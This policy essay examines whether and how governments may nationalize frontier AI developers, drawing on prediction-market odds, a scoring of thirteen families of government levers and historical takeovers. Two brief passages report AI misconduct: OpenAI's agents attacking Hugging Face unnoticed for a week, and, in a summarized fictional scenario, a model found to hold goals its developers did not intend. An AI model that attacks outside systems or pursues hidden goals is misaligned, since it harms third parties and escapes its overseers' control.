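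Kalash also counts Britain's designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 as a step towards state involvement. The step is mild, since the status mainly brings operators government help with emergencies such as cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute probably has more influence on frontier developers, because it has the expertise to find flaws in their models before release. It took part in the tests of Fable 5's safeguards, for example. Developers cooperate by agreement, and no British law requires them to submit models for testing.

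### Gulf funds: shares in the American developers

Gulf governments have the money to invest directly in the leading developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company set up in 2024 by the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, has bought into OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round of September 2025. In February 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company. At xAI's reported valuation of about $230 billion, Humain's investment amounted to a little over 1 percent. The sizes of most of the other stakes are not public.

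These funds have good reason to stay passive. A US government committee reviews foreign investments on security grounds, and it examines an investor more closely if it wants a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. The US government can also withhold the chips that Gulf states need for their own data centres, so it has more leverage over the funds than the funds have over the developers.

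A passive investor can still have influence if the company hopes for more money. Dario Amodei made this point in a message to Anthropic's staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He wrote that the prospect of Gulf investment in later rounds gives the investors some soft power, and that Anthropic should take what money it could get without conditions. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should weaken that influence, because the company can now raise money from the public.

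### Why China has little need to seize its developers

China has far more leverage over private companies than the United States does, and The Cairo Review argues that this makes formal seizure less necessary. Officials can steer developers through state-funded computing power, government purchases, technical standards and informal instructions. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, also require providers to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms for any public service that could sway opinion. Inspectors can make providers explain their training data and how their algorithms work. When the state has wanted a formal position inside a company, a very small shareholding has been enough. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's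 main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

A takeover could also ruin the company the state wanted to acquire. Chinese developers need elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and according to The Cairo Review, a nationalized developer could fall behind even with privileged access to state chips. Beijing might still consider a takeover, it suggests, if an indispensable company resisted guidance on military or security matters, if a model caused a major incident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. Even then, officials would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and control over who gets chips. The more likely danger is that state steering gradually becomes heavy enough to drive talent away. Outsiders seldom learn of informal instructions, so it is hard to know how much steering happens now or how often companies resist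 it.

### What a government can do without a developer of its own

| Government | Main instrument | Size of the commitment | Control it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Subsidized chips and investments that convert into shares | About $1.1 billion for the whole mission | Officials choose who gets support; small stakes |
| European Union | Advance purchases of computing time | Up to €10 billion with national money, about €2 billion of it in the first phase | Veto over ownership changes and sensitive foreign customers |
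| Britain | Investment and computing time for start-ups | Up to £500 million | Little over frontier developers |
| Gulf states | Minority stakes in American developers | $3 billion for Humain's stake in xAI; most others undisclosed | Little formal control |
| China | Computing power, purchases, filing rules and informal instructions | No single figure | Extensive, mostly without ownership |

Governments without a leading developer mostly fund and buy, but the European Union also regulates other countries' developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most powerful general-purpose models and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American companies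 that sell in Europe. But they only let the Commission keep a model out, and no European law could have restored access to Fable 5 when Washington cut it off.

The United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, try to direct them. Both also fund companies and buy stakes in them, as the US government did with Intel. Britain hosts a developer's headquarters but does not direct it, because ministers rely on the company's consent and its owner is in California.

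No government is known to have taken over a leading developer outright. Some governments do own AI developers. Abu Dhabi, for example, owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, but it founded the institute rather than taking it over. Most states could not afford to buy a leading developer. All the public money planned for Europe's gigafactories equals about 1 percent of OpenAI's valuation. An allied project like Belfield's would give middle-sized countries a larger role, but only if the United States wanted partners.

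Europe's procurement is slow, but it is more transparent than the deals Washington and Delhi have made. The EU published its conditions before anyone bid, so companies can read what officials may veto, and losing bidders can challenge the award in court. By contrast, Indians learned of their government's planned stake in Sarvam from a newspaper that quoted an unnamed official.

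## How likely each path is

The Cairo Review says soft nationalization is "already underway". *What AI nationalization could really look like*, a June 2026 article, calls a literal federal takeover of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind highly unlikely outside an extraordinary crisis. Both could be true, because soft nationalization doesn't require a takeover.

Forecasts can also depend on small details of wording. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* counts a government project that becomes the country's leading developer, but not a relationship that merely resembles the one between the government and its military contractors. Aschenbrenner expects something in between, a joint venture run much like the Pentagon's work with Boeing, so traders could argue over whether his prediction had come true.

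### What would count

Hard nationalization has happened if the government owns most of the voting shares in the developers that do most frontier training, or if it directs all frontier training by deciding which training runs take place and what they are for. A power to veto runs is not enough, because the companies would still choose what to train. Buying one failing developer would not count either, though it would satisfy a forecast about any single company.

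For soft nationalization, the Cairo Review's three stages can serve as grades:

1. **Visibility:** officials routinely see models before release, by law or by settled practice.
2. **Permission:** developers need officials' consent for some training runs, releases or customers.
3. **Integration:** officials direct part of a developer's work, for example by reserving its chips or running classified development inside the company.

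By December 2026 the United States had reached visibility. It reached permission for 18 days in June, when Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign users access to Fable 5. It also reached permission informally when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. It has only partly reached integration. Frontier models run on classified networks, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials shut it out rather than forcing it to comply.

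### The main forecasts

Aschenbrenner made the boldest forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He treats the project as inevitable, but leaves open when it will start, which allies will join and whether it will be competent. He calls the claim descriptive, but he expects a project for the same reasons he wants one, including Chinese spying and the danger of leaving superintelligence to a chief executive.

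Dubach found that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's technical predictions had come true or were on track, while most of his political predictions had not come true or events had gone the opposite way. This is some evidence against a theory in which capability drives politics, but Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028.

Cheng and Katzke, also writing in 2024, expected total nationalization only as a last resort. They noted that companies such as Google have integrated their AI teams with the rest of the business, so a government could not easily buy the AI part alone. But in one of their hypothetical scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. Regulation fails because private possession of the technology is itself dangerous, so the government buys the company, absorbs its staff and bans similar private research.

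In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the government gradually increases its control over a fictional American developer. After China steals one of the company's models, some officials want to nationalize the company, but the president settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. When a leak reveals that a newer model has goals its developers did not intend, officials join the company's executives on an oversight committee. In one of the two endings, the government also uses the Defense Production Act to shut down competing projects and transfer their computing power to the leading company. That would come close to hard nationalization, although the company keeps its shareholders. The scenario does not estimate the probability of the takeover.

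The Cairo Review expects the leading developers to stay private but to work increasingly like defence contractors, with security clearances, compulsory reports and priority for the government in a crisis. It sees the late 2020s as the important period, because the armed forces want frontier models just as developers need help with chips, power and permits. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last, and they expect governments to step in as AI becomes strategically important, though they don't commit to a particular form of intervention.

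### Predictions from people with a stake

Company leaders have an interest in the outcome, so their statements are weaker evidence. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Sam Altman had long thought a government project might be a better way to build AGI, but that it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". His forecast is a little more credible because it goes against his stated preference, but he also runs a company that would lose its independence under such a project.

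That month, Alex Karp of Palantir told technology leaders that companies are inviting nationalization if they eliminate white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military. By June, according to Lichtenberg, Karp thought supporters of nationalization had the momentum. Palantir sells software to the military, and Karp was urging other executives to behave differently, so he had reason to make nationalization sound imminent.

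*What AI nationalization could really look like* quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist who works on AI policy, as saying there are "different degrees of nationalization". The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show how likely each degree is. The article describes softer control as easier to imagine, through pre-release review, conditions on government purchases and national security contracts.

Others advocate an outcome without estimating how likely it is. The R Street Institute wants Washington to reject government control, while Schneier and Sanders want public ownership if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. Their scenario is a financial route to nationalization that most security forecasts leave out.

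On 30 November, AI developers asked for tighter limits on their work. Ya Libnan reports that Dario Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. These requests change the odds of government control. Cheng and Katzke expected huge resistance from the industry to a takeover, but some companies would now support a law requiring permission for training, even though it would restrain them.

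### What prediction markets say

There are published probabilities for nationalization, but they rest on very few people, and most predate the events of 2026.

The Metaculus forecasting question *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* had two forecasters, and a similar question on Manifold, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, had nine traders. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires the government to have dominant, though not necessarily complete, direct managerial authority. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* tests Aschenbrenner's forecast and requires at least 200 researchers at a secure site, a mainly national security purpose, and a trillion dollars spent on computing.

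| Question | Source | Date | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 2 | 75% |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 2 | 40% |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | Manifold | September 2025 | 9 | 78% |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | Manifold | September 2025 | 9 | 47% |
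| Aschenbrenner's project before 2029 | Manifold | January 2025 | 42 | 35% |
| A top US developer nationalized by 2030 | Manifold | January 2025 | Not given | 42% |
| OpenAI nationalized, or the Defense Production Act applied to it, by mid-2030 | Manifold | January 2025 | Not given | 31% |
| Any frontier developer nationalized by the US or UK by 2035 | Manifold | January 2025 | Not given | 44% |
| US control of Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | September 2024 | 7 | 22% |

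The figures don't fit together well. Manifold's traders gave a 42 percent chance that a top American developer would be nationalized by 2030, but only 44 percent on a question that allowed five more years and included a second country.

Metaculus forecasters put the chance of soft nationalization at 25 percent each for OpenAI and xAI, 22 percent for Anthropic, 12 percent for Google DeepMind, 34 percent for other companies, and 75 percent for at least one company. The last figure matches what the others would imply if they were independent, which is 1 − (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.78 × 0.88 × 0.66), or about 75 percent. But a policy such as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term reaches every supplier at once, so the chances are not independent, and either the 75 percent is too high or the figures for single companies are too low.

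Aschenbrenner's 35 percent also looks too high. A trillion dollars is more than Berg and Ho's largest project would spend in three years, and by December 2026 the government had about two years left to spend it.

Prices in busier markets can move sharply with the news. According to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, the implied chance that the government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 percent in three days in June. By early December, the government still had not taken a stake.

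Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports how one market reacted when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The market's estimate of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. The post attributes the recovery partly to an expectation that Anthropic would win on appeal. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit in September but still listed its shares in November. The episode is some evidence of how much one punishment could hurt the company, but it reveals little about the chance of a takeover.

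### Scoring the thirteen families of levers

Cheng and Katzke's list allows a better test, because each family of levers can be compared with what the government has done. In the table, "used" means the government has applied at least one lever in the family to a frontier developer, and "attempted" means it tried and got only part of what it wanted. Voluntary promises don't count as use. Terms that apply only inside one contract don't count either, unless the contract is itself the lever.

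| Family | Grade in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Used | Compulsory safety-test reports until January 2025; early access that Anthropic promised during the Fable 5 dispute |
| Government management | Proposed | Board seats in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill |
| Joint projects | Used | Agreements with the Pentagon and the Energy Department |
| Limits on development | Used, then dropped | Reports on large training runs until January 2025 |
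| Limits on customers | Used | The licence for foreign users of Fable 5 |
| Limits on uses | Attempted | Demands for safeguards on Fable 5 that nobody could bypass |
| Limits on computing power | Used | Export licences for chips |
| Personnel rules | Used | The June ban on access for Anthropic's foreign employees |
| Research secrecy | Absent | No known order classifying a developer's research |
| Cybersecurity rules | Proposed | A duty to report breaches, which the Super Intelligence Force is to examine |
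| Containment of models | Proposed | Voluntary controls in the White House Accord, which may become law |
| Shareholding | Proposed | OpenAI's 5 percent plan and Senator Sanders's fund |
| Profits and taxes | Proposed | Senator Sanders's one-time tax on stock |

Several grades are debatable. The government owns part of Intel, has claimed a share of Nvidia's sales to China, and has pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang. If chip suppliers counted as frontier developers, the shareholding, profits and management families would all move up to "used", raising the number of families with that grade from six to nine.

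The grade for limits on uses is doubtful because the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 to refuse more, and got a filter that blocks one technique, while the Pentagon wanted Claude to refuse less. The personnel rule lasted only 18 days and was a side effect of export law. "Absent" is the least certain grade because an order to keep research secret would probably be secret too.

Cheng and Katzke's view has some support, but the score of six out of thirteen overstates it. The government was already using three of the six families (oversight, development reports and chip controls) when they wrote. Most of the levers in use are also at the mild end of their families, and nobody has capped a developer's computing power or required approval for a training run. Cheng and Katzke expected control only to grow, yet President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order and the Commerce Department withdrew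 its letter on Fable 5. The record fits their claim that partial measures come first, but it is too early to tell whether ownership comes last.

### How strong the obstacles are

Price has grown more than any other obstacle to nationalization since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together could cost $2.4 trillion, and few politicians would want to defend spending that much. But the price deters a government only from buying the companies, not from monopolizing chips, and this obstacle would disappear if the companies failed.

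Britain took over Rolls-Royce that way in 1971. The government had been helping to pay for a new aircraft engine, and the costs bankrupted the company. A Conservative government that had promised not to rescue failing companies nationalized most of it within weeks, because the air force and many airlines depended on its engines. The company remained state-owned until 1987.

The law is a solid obstacle for now. Seizing a developer without a statute would probably fail in court, and President Trump and a Democratic Congress would both have to agree to a new statute, unless its supporters could override a veto. The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and intellectual property all at once. However, Congress can change laws quickly after a shock, so the strength of the legal obstacle depends on how reluctant politicians are to take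 over a developer.

The fear of losing innovation has weakened. Cheng and Katzke thought a takeover would require a "massive ideological shift" in a country committed to private competition. Since then, a Republican administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies. Researchers could still leave a nationalized developer, but that will matter less if AI takes over more of their work.

### Would a crisis remove them?

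The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington towards integration or beyond. At least three of them partly occurred in 2026.

One possible trigger is a model that crosses a recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer calls general release unsafe. Anthropic said roughly that about Mythos in April. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Amodei confirmed some of this and said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

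The Cairo Review describes another trigger, loss of visibility, in which officials learn of a training run or a leap in capability too late. A related problem arose in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week to realize it. Officials who rely on developers for information can't know what the developers have missed.

The third trigger is military dependence, which was visible in the Pentagon's six-month timetable for phasing out Claude. The last is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival's armed forces are using frontier models in a way that threatens America's lead. There is no clear public example of such a shock so far.

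The government responded with a voluntary testing scheme, a short export ban, a supply-chain designation and a voluntary accord. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for slower development, Congress had passed no new law. This counts against the idea that rising capability alone is enough to remove the obstacles. But the events that prompted these measures were mild versions of the triggers, and nobody is known to have died. For hard nationalization, the Cairo Review describes more severe triggers, such as a catastrophic cyber or biological attack, a major military crisis or a model close to superintelligence.

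Even a catastrophe might not lead to a takeover. Aschenbrenner's comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic better supports soft control than a takeover, because the government got its vaccines through contracts with companies such as Moderna and Pfizer, without taking ownership of them.

The US government took both hard and soft approaches after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ten weeks later, Congress transferred airport screening from private contractors to a new federal agency. The airlines, in financial trouble after the attacks, received cash and loan guarantees but stayed private. Screening was cheap to take over, the government could hire and train new staff, and many people blamed weak security on the contractors' low pay and poor training. Frontier developers are more like the airlines in cost and complexity, though they would look more like the screening companies if their carelessness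 had killed people.

Suppose the government would take over only after a catastrophe, and would do so in a third of such cases. The chance of hard nationalization before 2030 would then be 33 percent if a catastrophe by that date were certain, and 10 percent if the chance of a catastrophe were 30 percent. Both results are below the 40 to 47 percent forecast on Metaculus and Manifold. The one-third and 30 percent inputs are guesses, and a financial collapse could also lead to a takeover, but the higher forecasts are hard to justify on the record so far. The government seems more likely than not to return to requiring permission, by law or through pressure, since officials have already done so twice and Amodei wants Congress to authorize it.

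### Does soft control replace a takeover or prepare one?

Soft control could make a takeover unnecessary. Cheng and Katzke argued in reply to readers that a government that already controls the uses that matter for national security gains little from also owning the company. The defence industry is the best historical support for this. Companies such as Lockheed have built secret weapons for generations under close supervision, and the US government has rarely wanted to own them.

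AT&T's history supports the idea that concessions can help a company avoid nationalization, but only in peacetime. In 1913, while the postmaster general was campaigning for public ownership of the telephone network, AT&T agreed to stop buying up competitors and to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. The agreement helped AT&T stay private. In 1918 the government took over the network anyway because of the war.

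Other soft measures led to takeovers. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railway executives set up a board to coordinate their lines voluntarily. The board could not clear the congestion, and in December President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. In July 2008 Congress gave the government power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had argued that officials might never need such a power if investors knew it existed, but they used it less than six weeks after it became law.

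In both cases the milder arrangement had failed to deliver what the government needed, and the government already had the legal power to go further. Like the railway board, the White House Accord relies on competitors to keep voluntary promises. But Washington has no equivalent of the wartime railway law for AI. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only direct officials to draw up options, including nationalization, but passing it would be an early sign that Congress was preparing for a takeover.

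Soft control also makes a takeover easier in practice, because the government learns where the large computing clusters are, which staff hold clearances and how to run the models on its own networks. Officials may not be planning a takeover when they gather this information, but it would save them months if they later decided on one.

Whether officials nationalize frontier AI development may depend on competition. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to supply it instead. If one developer pulled far ahead and then refused to supply the government, officials would have no comparable alternative.
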